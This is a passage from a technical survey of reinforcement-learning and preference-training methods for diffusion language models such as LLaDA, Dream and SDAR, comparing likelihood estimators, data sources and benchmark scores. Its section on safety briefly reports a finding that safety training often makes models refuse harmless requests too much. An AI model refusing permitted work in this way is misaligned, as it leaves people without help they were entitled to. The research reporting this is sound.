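At 256 steps per answer, exact scoring takes 256 passes, and training has to backpropagate through each one. *d2* (Wang, Turok and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of passes by dividing the denoising path into $N$ equal segments. Its estimator, StepMerge, scores all the tokens unmasked in a segment from the text as it stood at the segment's start. With 128 steps and $N=16$, each pass covers eight steps. Setting $N=T$, the total number of steps, gives the exact token probabilities, and $N=1$ gives the one-step estimate of diffu-GRPO.

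Merging introduces an error because a token revealed late in a segment gets a probability that ignores the tokens revealed just before it. Wang, Turok and colleagues measure the error as the KL divergence $D_N$ between the exact path distribution and the merged one, and prove that

$$D_N\le L\log\!\left(\frac TN+1\right)+L\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how much predictions can change within a segment. The bound falls as $N$ grows, but it is very loose. At $N=T$ the true error is zero, while the bound still allows at least 0.69 per token. The experiments are a better guide to choosing $N$. On Sudoku, 16 segments did about as well as 32 or 64 for much less computation, while runs with very few segments did not reliably reach good accuracy.

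With the same amount of computation, d2 beat diffu-GRPO on LLaDA in Sudoku, Countdown and GSM8K, and by a smaller margin in MATH500. On Dream 7B, d2 reached 91% on Sudoku and 80% on GSM8K, compared with 79% and 73% for diffu-GRPO. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, the two methods tied at the training length of 256 tokens. At 512 tokens, d2 scored 40.9% and diffu-GRPO scored 34.8%, below the model's 37.8% before reinforcement learning.

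AGRPO computes the exact token probabilities for a random selection of steps. As Ma and colleagues describe it, the method treats the sum over steps as an expectation and estimates it by sampling. If $g_t$ is the gradient from step $t$ and $S$ is a random set of $K$ steps, then

$$\frac TK\sum_{t\in S}g_t$$

has the same average as the full sum. AGRPO thus accepts noise where StepMerge accepts bias. It doesn't train the choice of positions. Its best scores with LLaDA, according to Ma and colleagues, are 88.1% on GSM8K, 42.0% on MATH500, 82.4% on Countdown and 95.2% on Sudoku.

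Singh and Belilovsky (2026), in *RL Post-Training Diffusion Language Models Along Their Own Generation Paths*, report the best test accuracy among a run's checkpoints. They state that d1, SPG and RSPO do the same, and that AGRPO takes the best of its last 150 steps. These scores are probably somewhat too high, because choosing a checkpoint by its test score favours lucky ones.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback*, choose steps according to how unsure the model was. LLaDA and Dream reveal over 80% of their tokens with a probability of at least 0.9, so most steps involve little choice. The uncertain tokens are often connecting words in maths and instruction verbs in code. For each step, their method computes $u_t$, the average negative log-probability of the tokens revealed there. It then samples steps with weights proportional to $e^{u_t/\kappa}$,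 where $\kappa$ is a temperature.

At each selected step, the method scores every token that is still masked, not just the ones revealed next, and drops those with a very low probability. This extracts more signal from each pass, but the gradient is no longer exact, for two reasons. The method selects uncertain steps more often than others without correcting for it, and the loss includes probabilities that the sampler never used. The resulting loss resembles an ELBO whose masks come from the real denoising path. He, Chen and colleagues report gains for LLaDA and Dream in maths and code.

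### Block-by-block models

In LLaDA, every position attends to every other, so revealing one token changes the internal state at all positions, and each step of the denoising path needs its own forward pass. In a block model such as SDAR, each position attends only to its own block and earlier ones, so later blocks can't change the internal state of a finished block.

Training can place the finished answer and a partly masked copy in one long sequence. Each masked block attends to itself and to the finished blocks before it, so one pass can score the first step of every block, the next pass the second step, and so on. A 1,000-token answer written one token at a time takes 1,000 steps, but with blocks of four tokens, four passes over the doubled sequence give the exact probability of every token. Larger blocks allow more parallel writing but need more passes.

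*Revolutionizing Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diffusion Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this in TraceRL. For models with full attention, TraceRL merges neighbouring steps, much as d2 does. In the experiments on Dream, it merges eight steps at a time. Its objective is GRPO with one clipped ratio per token, where each probability depends on everything revealed in earlier steps.

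Before any reinforcement learning, researchers tested how much the mismatch between training masks and decoding order matters. They fine-tuned Dream 7B on 2,000 worked solutions with different masking patterns and measured accuracy on MATH500.

| Masking during fine-tuning | Tokens processed (millions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random, one mask per solution | 1.1 | 39.6 |
| Random, 35 masks per solution | 39.2 | 45.1 |
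| Left to right in blocks of 16, random within each block | 39.2 | 52.6 |
| The model's own unmasking order | 39.2 | 54.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from processing the solution in blocks from left to right. Using the model's own order adds less than two points, and part of that comes from training on more tokens, since doubling the masks in the block version raises its score to 53.4%. For SDAR with blocks of four, the model's own order adds only about one point. *SPG* likewise finds that masks that follow LLaDA's blocks work much better than fully random ones. An ELBO with suitable masks can therefore remove much of the mismatch without a recorded path.

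DCoLT, TraceRL and d2 are the best documented of the path-based methods. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after training.

| | DCoLT | TraceRL | d2 (StepMerge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | LLaDA 8B | SDAR 8B Chat | LLaDA 8B Instruct |
| Reward | correct answer or all tests passed | correct answer or program | correct answer to each task |
| GSM8K | 78.3 → 88.1 | 91.1 → 92.3 | 75.7 → 85.0 |
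| MATH or MATH500 | 38.9 → 44.6 | 74.3 → 78.5 | 35.4 → 41.6 |
| Code | HumanEval: 39.6 → 59.1 | LiveCodeBench: 18.5 → 25.9 | HumanEval: 37.8 → 40.9 |
| Sudoku | – | – | 11.8 → 91.9 |

The TraceRL model outperforms the autoregressive Qwen2.5 7B on MATH500 (74.0%) and nearly matches it on LiveCodeBench (26.9%). Much of this performance comes from SDAR, which already matched Qwen2.5 on MATH500 before this training. On SDAR, TraceRL also learned faster than versions of UniGRPO and coupled-GRPO confined to each block. This is the most direct evidence that using the real denoising order helps in reinforcement learning.

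Exact scoring takes even less compute with a different kind of attention. Wang, Turok and colleagues describe models in which masked positions ignore one another and each revealed token attends only to itself and to tokens revealed earlier. One pass over a doubled sequence then gives the token probabilities for the whole path. LLaDA wasn't trained with this attention, and imposing it gives an average log-probability of −3.05 per token instead of the true −0.13. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for this attention, the exact method raised GSM8K accuracy from 62% to 67%, while diffu-GRPO reached 63%.

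### DiRL's claim to be unbiased

Zhu, Wan and colleagues (2025) call DiPO, their algorithm in *DiRL*, the first unbiased version of GRPO for diffusion language models. DiPO trains SDAR, and its token probabilities are exact, for the reason given above.

DiPO's claim to be first is hard to defend. TraceRL had used the same token ratio on SDAR three months earlier, with clipping and rewards standardized within each group. Zhu, Wan and colleagues say that TraceRL's probabilities are unbiased but that it doesn't implement GRPO, although its objective has all the usual parts. DiPO does remove one distortion in TraceRL, which averages over the tokens in a step instead of summing over them as the path likelihood does, so tokens revealed in large groups count for less. But DCoLT had already combined GRPO with the full path probability, including positions, in May 2025.

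DiPO's ratio also leaves out the choice of which positions to reveal. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* constructs a small problem in which the token gradient is zero along a direction that raises the reward. In DiRL's dynamic decoding, the sampler reveals every token whose top probability exceeds 0.9. This fixed rule adds no gradient term of its own, but a small change in the weights can push a token over the threshold and alter every later step, an effect the token gradient misses. DiPO is therefore unbiased only for a fixed choice of positions.

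DiRL's model scores 85.1% on MATH500, compared with 76.7% for TraceRL's 8B model in the same tests. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from DiPO, because Zhu, Wan and colleagues first fine-tuned SDAR on long solutions written by GLM-4.6 and report no score for the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning. On the AIME 2024 competition, the DiRL model's answers average 5,434 tokens, five times the length of the TraceRL model's. The engineering gain is clearer, since a faster implementation of block attention cut training time per step almost sixfold and the whole training loop ran 2.5 times as fast as TraceRL's.

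### Credit for individual steps

Outcome rewards give every step of a denoising path the same advantage, so a step that nearly led to a wrong answer is reinforced as much as the step that corrected it. TraceRL can train a second network to predict the reward from each partly finished text, which made training more stable for its 4B model. GRPO had removed this kind of network to save computation.

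Singh and Belilovsky's method, PACT, learns a similar score $f(z)$ for each partly masked text and uses it directly in the loss for a step:

$$\left(\sum_{i\in U_t}\log\frac{p_\theta(y^i\mid z_{t-1},x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^i\mid z_{t-1},x)}-\big[f(z_t)-f(z_{t-1})\big]\right)^2.$$

A second term pulls $f$ towards the final reward. If a step makes a correct answer more likely, $f$ rises, and the loss raises the probability of the tokens revealed at that step. With LLaDA, scores rose most on the puzzles, by 72.6 points on Sudoku and 55.7 on Countdown, compared with 12.0 on MATH500 and 9.9 on GSM8K. PACT reached AGRPO's best GSM8K accuracy with about half the training compute.

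Other methods compare alternatives at a given point in the denoising process. *Read the Trace, Steer the Path* (2026) branches from a fixed intermediate step. *Diffusion-State Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) fills in the same partly masked text in several ways, reusing stored predictions to avoid running the whole sampler again.

### Learning how many tokens to reveal

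An autoregressive model has no counterpart to the choice of positions, so there was no existing recipe for training it. DCoLT learns which positions to fill but fixes how many. Chen, Ratliff and colleagues (2025), in *dUltra*, let the model learn both. A small planner gives each masked position $i$ its own probability $q_i$ of being revealed, and the sampler decides each position independently:

$$s_\theta(U_t\mid z_{t-1},x)=\prod_{i\in U_t}q_i\prod_{i\in M\setminus U_t}(1-q_i),$$

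with $M$ the set of masked positions. A randomly initialized planner reveals far too many tokens at once, so Chen, Ratliff and colleagues first train it to imitate an existing confidence rule, Fast-dLLM. The reward for reinforcement learning then combines correctness, a charge for each decoding step, and the likelihood that a Qwen2.5 teacher gives to the answer.

Plain GRPO failed even though the path likelihood was exact. All the $q_i$ fell to zero, and the planner stopped revealing tokens. Chen, Ratliff and colleagues suspect that a low-scoring answer lowers the probability of every decision on its path, including the sound ones. That alone would not explain a steady fall. Advantages in a group add up to zero, so the probability of a decision that is equally common on good and bad paths should rise as often as it falls. Another possible cause is the teacher reward, which they note is high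 for very slow decoding and which may have outweighed the penalty for extra steps. A run without the teacher reward could help separate the two explanations.

They fixed this by setting all negative advantages to zero, so that training uses only better-than-average answers. This stabilized the planner but biased the gradient. For token predictions, however, *SPG* found that ignoring bad answers lowered scores by up to 24 points.

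The learned order mainly makes these models faster. With blocks of 32 tokens, the trained model scored 81.3% on GSM8K in an average of 21 steps, while Fast-dLLM with the original LLaDA scored 77.6% in 57. On MATH500, the trained model used 33 steps instead of 77 but scored slightly lower, 35.5% against 37.2%.

### Paths compared with the ELBO

A path-based gradient is unbiased if it includes the choice of positions, covers all steps or a fair sample of them, and comes from the current model's own answers. Few of the methods above meet all these conditions. StepMerge approximates the token probabilities, AGRPO and DiPO omit the choice of positions, and dUltra discards bad answers. Reusing a batch for several updates also adds error, as in ordinary GRPO. Still, these errors are usually easier to control than the gap between the ELBO and the likelihood, since using more segments or fewer updates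 per batch shrinks them.

Compute depends heavily on how often training reuses each batch. In ESPO's compute formula, a pass with gradients counts as three sampling passes. For answers generated in 256 steps, with eight updates per batch, ESPO with two mask pairs requires the equivalent of 352 sampling passes per answer. Scoring the full path would require 6,400, about 18 times as many, and scoring it in 16 segments would require 640. With one update per batch, the full path requires less than four times as much compute as ESPO's ELBO estimate.

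The extra accuracy has so far been modest. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* reports that StepMerge with tokens alone scores slightly below *SPG*, by no more than a point, on all four benchmarks at 256 tokens. Only the version that also trains positions scores higher than *SPG*, by 2.0 to 2.5 points. On Countdown, the best result Ma and colleagues list for d2 is 56.6%, far below the 82.0% for ESPO, which uses the ELBO. Outside block models, then, better masks and a corrected bound can work about as well as the path's token probabilities.

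Path-based training also ties the model more closely to the sampler that produced the paths. When Chen, Ratliff and colleagues replaced dUltra's planner with the Fast-dLLM rule after training, GSM8K accuracy fell from 81.3% to 75.4% and MBPP accuracy from 37.0% to 20.4%. The rule also took fewer steps, which accounts for some of the loss. Smaller changes to the sampling setup do less harm. TraceRL's 8B model, trained with a confidence threshold, gained 4.8 points on MATH500 when sampled with that threshold and 4.2 when sampled with a fixed number of tokens per step. DCoLT's gain on MATH shrank from 5.7 points at the training length of 256 tokens to 3.4 at 512.

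These methods also need a sequence of denoising steps to score. A preference pair contains two finished texts, often from another model, with no record of the unmasking order. Prompts with automatic rewards are easy to use with these methods because the model being trained writes every answer and the sampler can log each step.

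## Where the preference data and rewards came from

As far as the papers document their sources, other models wrote most of the preference pairs used to train diffusion language models. Reinforcement-learning runs take only prompts and methods for scoring answers from outside sources.

### LLaDA 1.5's internal pairs

Zhu and colleagues collected the 350,000 preference pairs for LLaDA 1.5 internally and printed two as examples. About 35% of the pairs concern creative writing, 18% knowledge questions, 16% language-processing tasks, 14% mathematics, 7% recommendations, 5% code and 3% reasoning. The remaining 2% or so, around 7,000 pairs, cover safety and everything else.

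LLaDA 1.5 takes the small shares of maths and code in its preference data as a sign that VRPO needs little domain-specific data. But the maths share, 14%, is about 49,000 pairs, four fifths the size of UltraFeedback's whole training set.

Before training, Zhu and colleagues removed samples with personal information or offensive content, then near-duplicates. They used reward models to rank the rest and select high-quality samples, then replaced some of the chosen responses with outputs from state-of-the-art language models. The 2025 preprint instead describes the first step as removing low-quality samples. In both versions, they don't identify the state-of-the-art models or say how many responses they replaced. They write about aligning the model with human preferences, but the only judgments of the data they describe came from reward models.

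The replacement changes what the model learns from a pair. Two responses from the same model differ mainly in how well it did on each attempt. When a stronger model writes the chosen response, the two also differ in style, length and knowledge, and DPO pushes the model being trained toward the stronger model's response in all of these. The strongest language models of early 2025 were autoregressive, so part of LLaDA 1.5's preference training was almost certainly imitation of autoregressive models.

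The added supervised loss probably strengthens this effect. At the start of training, DPO raises the ELBO of each chosen response with a weight of $\beta/2=0.1$, and the supervised loss has a weight of 0.05. If the supervised loss covers the chosen responses and sums over tokens as the ELBO does, it raises the total weight on them to 0.15. Its weight also stays at 0.05 as the model learns to rank the pair correctly, while DPO's weight shrinks.

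Improving the chosen response can help both by giving the model a better example to imitate and by widening the contrast with the rejected response. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes the delta learning hypothesis, that the difference in quality between two responses matters more than how good either of them is. One recipe based on this hypothesis needs no judge, because it always prefers the answer from Qwen3 32B to the one from Qwen3 0.6B, a much smaller model in the same family. The autoregressive models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 were trained with delta learning.

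Supervised training on only the chosen responses in LLaDA 1.5's preference data would show how much of the gain comes from imitating them. The VRPO ablation can't show this because it keeps the preference pairs fixed and varies only the masks.

### Public preference datasets

For each prompt in UltraFeedback, four language models drawn from a pool each write a response. To make the responses more varied, the pipeline tells each model to follow a principle such as helpfulness, truthfulness or honesty. GPT-4 then scores the responses. According to Melikidze and colleagues, the highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one, and a random pick from the other three becomes the rejected one. The rejected response is therefore the second-best of the four in a third of the pairs.

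Developers trained autoregressive models such as Zephyr and Tulu 3 on preference data like UltraFeedback. Researchers later used UltraFeedback to train the diffusion model LLaDA with ELBO-KTO and SDPO.

The smaller kto-mix-14k is the unpaired counterpart of dpo-mix-7k, a preference set from the company Argilla. Jindal and colleagues don't say which models wrote its responses.

Zhu and colleagues also trained LLaDA on the open dataset Math Step DPO 10K to check that VRPO's benefit didn't depend on their internal pairs. The dataset comes from work on Step-DPO, a variant of DPO that compares single reasoning steps instead of complete solutions. The idea of a "next step" presupposes that the model writes from left to right. LLaDA can still learn from such a pair if the earlier steps are treated as part of the prompt, but it may settle a later step first when it writes its own answers.

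LLaDA2.0's set of 1.5 million preference pairs is the largest of these and the least documented. Bie and colleagues list the areas the pairs cover but don't say who wrote or judged the responses.

Dream also borrowed instruction data from autoregressive projects, but not their preference data. A table in Ye and colleagues' report lists the instruction data as "alignment pairs", but each pair is an instruction and a single answer. Tulu 3, one of the sources, also came with a preference set, which Dream's training didn't use. Ye and colleagues describe their three epochs of fine-tuning as lightweight and leave more advanced recipes to future work.

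### Prompts and checkers for reinforcement learning

Most GRPO runs on diffusion models use no human preferences. Maths runs take questions from sets such as GSM8K and compare the final answer with the known one. Coding runs use problems from AceCoder, which includes unit tests, and Sudoku runs need only a program that checks the rules. These checks work unchanged on diffusion models because they depend only on the finished answer.

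Prompts transfer a little less easily, because their difficulty has to suit the model. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, about two thirds of its groups of eight answers contain no correct one, and it learns nothing from those groups. A model can therefore learn very little from a question set that worked well for a weaker or stronger one.

Few of these runs used a reward model trained on preferences. MMaDA used one for images. SDPO's reward model for proteins predicted stability, and dUltra's Qwen2.5 teacher scored how likely an answer was, so neither measured preferences.

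Diffusion models can also use the older two-stage method, which relies on a separate reward model that Ma and colleagues describe as a proxy for human feedback. Like a unit test, such a reward model evaluates finished text, so an existing one could score LLaDA's answers without being modified. LLaDA could then learn from human preferences using its own answers.

Some reinforcement-learning recipes still use text from other models. DiRL fine-tuned SDAR on long solutions generated by GLM-4.6 before its GRPO stage. Zhu and colleagues mention another method, IGPO, which inserts parts of a correct worked solution while the model is generating. This suits diffusion models because they can fill in text around fixed passages.

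### How well preference data carry over between autoregressive models

A dataset that works for one autoregressive model may not work for another, so a mixed result on LLaDA would not by itself show that diffusion is the obstacle. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained eight autoregressive models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five open preference datasets, keeping all training settings the same. The table summarizes the change in each model's average score over 14 benchmarks.

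| Dataset | Mean gain (points) | Smallest | Largest | Models improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 3.1 | 1.3 | 4.3 | 8 of 8 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.9 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 8 of 8 |
| ORPO | 1.2 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 7 of 8 |
| HelpSteer | 0.5 | −0.4 | 1.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 0.4 | −1.4 | 2.0 | 6 of 8 |

TuluDPO is the best of the five preference sets for every model, so the quality of a set seems to carry over fairly well across models. Its size may explain part of its lead, since it has roughly 270,000 pairs, far more than the others.

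Results on single benchmarks are less predictable. Training on UltraFeedback raised Qwen2.5 7B's score on the instruction-following test IFEval from 68.1% to 75.7%, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.5% to 71.6%. Both models had first gone through the same supervised fine-tuning.

LLaDA's results with ELBO-KTO on UltraFeedback allow a rough comparison across the two kinds of model. The table shows how many points each score changed on the five benchmarks both papers report.

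| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | LLaDA 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +2.28 | +3.66 | +3.26 |
| MMLU | +0.23 | +0.91 | +0.58 |
| GPQA | +0.25 | +0.08 | +0.67 |
| HellaSwag | +1.88 | +0.95 | −0.75 |
| HumanEval | +3.66 | +3.39 | 0.00 |

LLaDA gained about as much as the autoregressive models on maths, knowledge and science. It did not share their gains on commonsense and code, although the code gains were only about six of HumanEval's 164 problems. Llama and Qwen also used a different objective, DPO on pairs. Still, these results don't suggest that UltraFeedback is much less useful for a diffusion model than for an autoregressive one.

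The labels themselves are noisy, whichever model is trained on them. Djuhera and colleagues scored every response with a separate reward model, and its scores matched the recorded choice only 70% to 80% of the time in all the sets except the code pairs. Their own mixture, UltraMix, drops the pairs where the two conflicted and favours well-written prompts. It has 190,000 pairs and beat TuluDPO on all eight models, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. The benefit of better filtering therefore also seems to carry over across models, so it would be natural to try it on LLaDA.

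### Answers the model didn't write

Most stored pairs are off-policy for LLaDA, meaning that another model wrote the answers. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, measured how much this matters for autoregressive models. They compared pairs built from UltraFeedback's stored responses with pairs built from each model's own answers to the same prompts. The same judge, PairRM, labelled both sets.

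The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after one round of DPO. The last column shows how often PairRM ranked the starting model's own answers above the stored ones.

| Model | Before | Stored pairs | Own answers | Own answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 62% |
| Zephyr 7B (supervised only) | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 35% |
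| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 23% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 22% |

Llama 3 gained three times as much from training on its own answers as from stored ones, while Zephyr gained more than twice as much from the stored ones. After Zephyr's first round on stored pairs, a second round on them added 3.0 points, while a round on its own new answers added 12.5. Sun and colleagues' explanation is that a weak model rarely writes an answer good enough to learn from, so it first needs to train on a wide range of better ones.

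Zephyr was also trained on pairs written by Llama 3, which are off-policy but less varied and higher in quality than UltraFeedback's. Starting from the supervised model, training on these pairs added 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own answers (5.6) and far less than UltraFeedback (12.7). Variety seems to matter more at first than who wrote the answers. In the second round, the Llama 3 pairs added 8.6 points, more than UltraFeedback but less than Zephyr's own answers.

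From these results, Sun and colleagues derive the rule that training should use stored pairs as long as the judge prefers them to the model's own answers. (The formula printed in their paper swaps the two counts, but the algorithm and the results follow the rule as stated here.) The rule fails at least once. After a first round of training on its own answers, Zephyr's answers won 58% of comparisons, but it still gained more from stored pairs.

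In the judge results for ELBO-KTO, GPT-4o mini compared LLaDA's answers with both the chosen and the rejected responses in each dataset. Averaged over the two comparisons, LLaDA's answers win about 49% of the time on UltraFeedback and 41% on kto-mix-14k. By Sun and colleagues' rule, LLaDA should learn more from stored pairs on kto-mix-14k, and neither source should have a clear advantage on UltraFeedback. This is only a rough guide, because the judge is different and the rule comes from autoregressive models.

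Off-policy text might harm a diffusion model more than the rule suggests. When an autoregressive model trains on another model's answer of $L$ tokens, it predicts from $L$ contexts, one for each prefix. Random masking can produce $2^L$ contexts from the same answer. LLaDA's sampler would pass through very few of them even if it wrote that exact answer, because it fills in high-confidence tokens first. Stored pairs therefore train the model on text it is unlikely to write, and mostly from contexts its sampler would not reach.

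The ELBO may also be looser on such text, because a model's predictions are less likely to be consistent across unmasking orders when the text is unlike its training data.

There are also reasons to expect less trouble from stored preference pairs. LLaDA was trained to predict randomly masked tokens in text it didn't generate, so DPO on stored pairs is quite similar to its earlier training. Dream and LLaDA2.0 were initialized from autoregressive models, so the style of such models may be closer to theirs than to LLaDA's.

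*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO is more stable and effective for autoregressive models when they are first fine-tuned on the preference data. Zhu and colleagues don't describe this step for LLaDA 1.5, and mention only the small supervised loss during training.

Zhu and colleagues do not investigate the mismatch between preference data and the way a diffusion model learns. This is a significant gap because a lower-variance estimate would not correct the mismatch.

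One could test this by repeating Sun and colleagues' experiment with LLaDA, using VRPO on both sets of pairs. Computation may be one reason to keep using stored pairs, since generating new ones would take about eight times as much as training on them. With eight masks, VRPO needs the equivalent of about 64 sampling passes per pair, if a pass with gradients counts as three, while generating two new answers in 256 steps each takes 512.

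### Safety and other untested preferences

Safety is the largest gap in these experiments. At most about 7,000 of LLaDA 1.5's preference pairs concern safety, and none of the model's nine benchmarks tests it. Bie and colleagues evaluated LLaDA2.0 on 47 benchmarks, including four grouped under "Agent & Alignment", but those four cover tool use and instruction following. Jindal and colleagues describe safety filter signals as a natural source of unpaired feedback, but they trained and tested on general data.

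Results on other preferences may not predict how well safety training would work. Safety training depends heavily on making harmful answers less probable, which is where the ELBO is least reliable. Training can lower a harmful answer's ELBO much more than its actual probability, so the loss could make the model look much safer than it is. A safety evaluation would therefore have to sample answers from the model instead of relying on its likelihood estimates.

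It would also have to include harmless requests. *Suan* (2026), a study of safety training on eight language models, finds that standard DPO-style methods often make models refuse too much and become less useful. A diffusion model trained on the same pairs could fail by answering harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones.

Creative writing makes up more than a third of LLaDA 1.5's preference pairs. Of the nine benchmarks, only the three that use GPT-4 as a judge could measure it, and they mix it with many other kinds of request. None of the nine uses human readers' preferences between answers.

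## Runs that keep the data and change the objective

Testing whether the preference data or the likelihood estimate limits a diffusion model would require fixing the data and varying everything else. No published study seems to have done this in full. The most useful partial tests are two runs that trained LLaDA on the same preference pairs with different likelihood estimates.

### What a decisive experiment would need

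The two models should differ only in how they generate text. *DiffRetriever* (2026), a study of text search, treats Dream and Qwen2.5, the model Dream was built from, as its closest pair, and LLaDA and LLaMA 3 as a looser match. Even Dream, though, has had a good deal of training that Qwen2.5 has not. Both models would go through the same supervised fine-tuning and then train on the same preference pairs, such as those in UltraFeedback.

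Dream would need several DPO runs, one for each likelihood estimate: the one-step estimate, a single random mask, eight shared masks, and the exact likelihood under its real sampler. For Qwen2.5, ordinary DPO gives the exact baseline. A second Qwen2.5 run could use a deliberately noisy likelihood, computed from a random set $S$ of $l$ tokens:

$$\widehat{\log\pi}_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{L}{l}\sum_{k\in S}\log\pi_\theta(y^k\mid x,y^{<k}).$$

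Like the ELBO estimate, this estimate is unbiased, and changing $l$ changes its noise. If this noise reduced Qwen2.5's accuracy as much as using a single mask reduces Dream's, the problem would be noise rather than diffusion. Two more runs would test the data, one with supervised training on the chosen responses alone and one using DPO with randomly swapped labels.

Giving both models the same number of updates might be unfair. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares small models trained with identical data, steps and dimensions. The autoregressive model converged faster but overfitted earlier. Preference training may behave differently, but it would be safer to compare whole learning curves and choose checkpoints using separate validation questions.

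The experiment would also need repeated runs. If scores vary between runs as much as Zhu and colleagues measured for VRPO, an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference would require about seven runs of each kind on GSM8K and about 17 on GPQA. This is feasible because, at LLaDA 1.5's GPU time per pair, an eight-mask run on UltraFeedback would take roughly 70 GPU-hours.

### Naive DPO and VRPO on the same pairs

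The 2025 preprint by Zhu and colleagues compares LLaDA 1.5 only with LLaDA 8B Instruct, so LLaDA 1.5's gains could come from the new preference pairs, from VRPO or from both. The ACL version adds a run with naive DPO, which uses one mask per estimate and separate masks for the trained and reference models. All runs use the same 350,000 pairs.

| Benchmark | LLaDA Instruct | Naive DPO | LLaDA 1.5 (VRPO) | VRPO, mean of three runs (95% interval) |
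|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 80.7 | 83.3 | 82.9 (81.4 to 84.3) |
| MATH | 42.2 | 41.6 | 42.6 | 43.0 (42.2 to 43.8) |
| GPQA | 33.3 | 34.3 | 36.9 | 35.7 (33.1 to 38.3) |
| HumanEval | 49.4 | 48.2 | 52.4 | 52.0 (50.3 to 53.7) |
| MBPP | 41.0 | 41.4 | 42.8 | 42.3 (40.4 to 44.1) |
| IFEval | 62.2 | 62.0 | 66.2 | 65.1 (62.8 to 67.4) |
| Arena-Hard | 10.0 | 11.9 | 14.3 | – |
| AlignBench (out of 10) | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.9 | – |
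| MTBench (out of 10) | 7.2 | 7.1 | 7.3 | – |

LLaDA 1.5 beats both other models on all nine benchmarks, but it was a slightly lucky run, scoring above the three-run mean on five of the six repeated benchmarks. With the mean in place of LLaDA 1.5's score, VRPO's gain over LLaDA falls from 3.6 to 2.4 points on GPQA and from 4.0 to 2.9 on IFEval. The intervals for GPQA and MBPP include LLaDA's score, and the MATH interval just reaches it, so of the six, the gain is clear only on GSM8K, HumanEval and IFEval.

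The comparison with naive DPO is weaker on individual benchmarks, because Zhu and colleagues report only one naive run. If naive DPO varies as much from run to run as VRPO does, only the difference on HumanEval is significant at the usual 5% level. But all six differences favour VRPO. Averaged over these benchmarks, LLaDA scores 51.1, naive DPO 51.4 and VRPO 53.5. The 2.1-point gap between VRPO and naive DPO is about six times its standard error, if scores on different benchmarks vary independently. The estimate therefore made a real difference with these pairs.

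### Are the pairs inert without a good estimate?

Training on the pairs with naive DPO changed LLaDA more than the average gain of 0.3 points suggests. GSM8K rose by 2.1 points, more than three times the run-to-run standard deviation, and Arena-Hard rose by 1.9, while HumanEval fell by 1.2.

The naive run also completes a small grid with three runs from the variance ablation. These are averages over the same six benchmarks, with one run per cell:

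| | Separate masks | Shared masks |
|---|---|---|
| One mask per estimate | 51.4 | 51.9 |
| Four masks per estimate | 52.4 | 53.6 |

With one mask, sharing adds 0.5 points, which could be chance. Scores rise on HumanEval (from 48.2 to 50.6) and IFEval (from 62.0 to 63.9) but fall on GSM8K (from 80.7 to 80.1). With four masks, sharing adds 1.2 points. The benefit of the pairs seems to grow gradually as the estimate improves, rather than appearing only above some threshold.

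The DPO gradient may explain this. As with four separate masks, the noise makes the weight on each pair almost random, but each pair still pushes the ELBO of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. Naive DPO then resembles unweighted DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues found could make a model degenerate.

The weight also depends on which masks the sampler draws. An unusually hard mask for the chosen response lowers the trained model's ELBO estimate, which lowers the score and moves the weight towards 1. Naive DPO should therefore learn about chosen responses mostly from heavily masked copies and about rejected ones mostly from lightly masked copies. Sharing masks removes most of this distortion.

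If the naive DPO run included the small supervised loss used for LLaDA 1.5, some of its improvement on GSM8K could come from imitating good answers rather than from learning preferences.

The untuned settings may also put naive DPO at a disadvantage, because $\beta=0.2$ multiplies the noise along with the signal. A much smaller $\beta$ would keep naive DPO's weights away from 0 and 1, so it might score above 51.4 with a tuned $\beta$.

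### The same maths pairs in two kinds of model

Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Math Step DPO 10K, an open dataset that Lai, Tian and colleagues (*Step-DPO*, 2024) built for autoregressive models. Lai and colleagues had a model solve maths problems in numbered steps, then found the first wrong step in each failed solution, by hand or with GPT-4. They then had the model continue from the last correct step until some continuations reached the right answer. In each pair, the first step of a successful continuation is preferred to the wrong step.

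| Model and objective | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B, naive DPO | 78.6 → 77.1 | 42.2 → 42.1 |
| LLaDA 8B, VRPO | 78.6 → 78.8 | 42.2 → 42.6 |
| Qwen2 7B, Step-DPO | 88.2 → 88.5 | 54.8 → 55.8 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B after supervised training, Step-DPO | 86.7 → 86.7 | 52.9 → 54.1 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B after reinforcement learning, Step-DPO | 88.2 → 88.7 | 51.7 → 53.2 |

VRPO's gain of 0.2 points on GSM8K is well within the variation between runs, so it shows at most that VRPO did not lower the score. Naive DPO's loss of 1.5 points is probably real, although it also comes from a single run.

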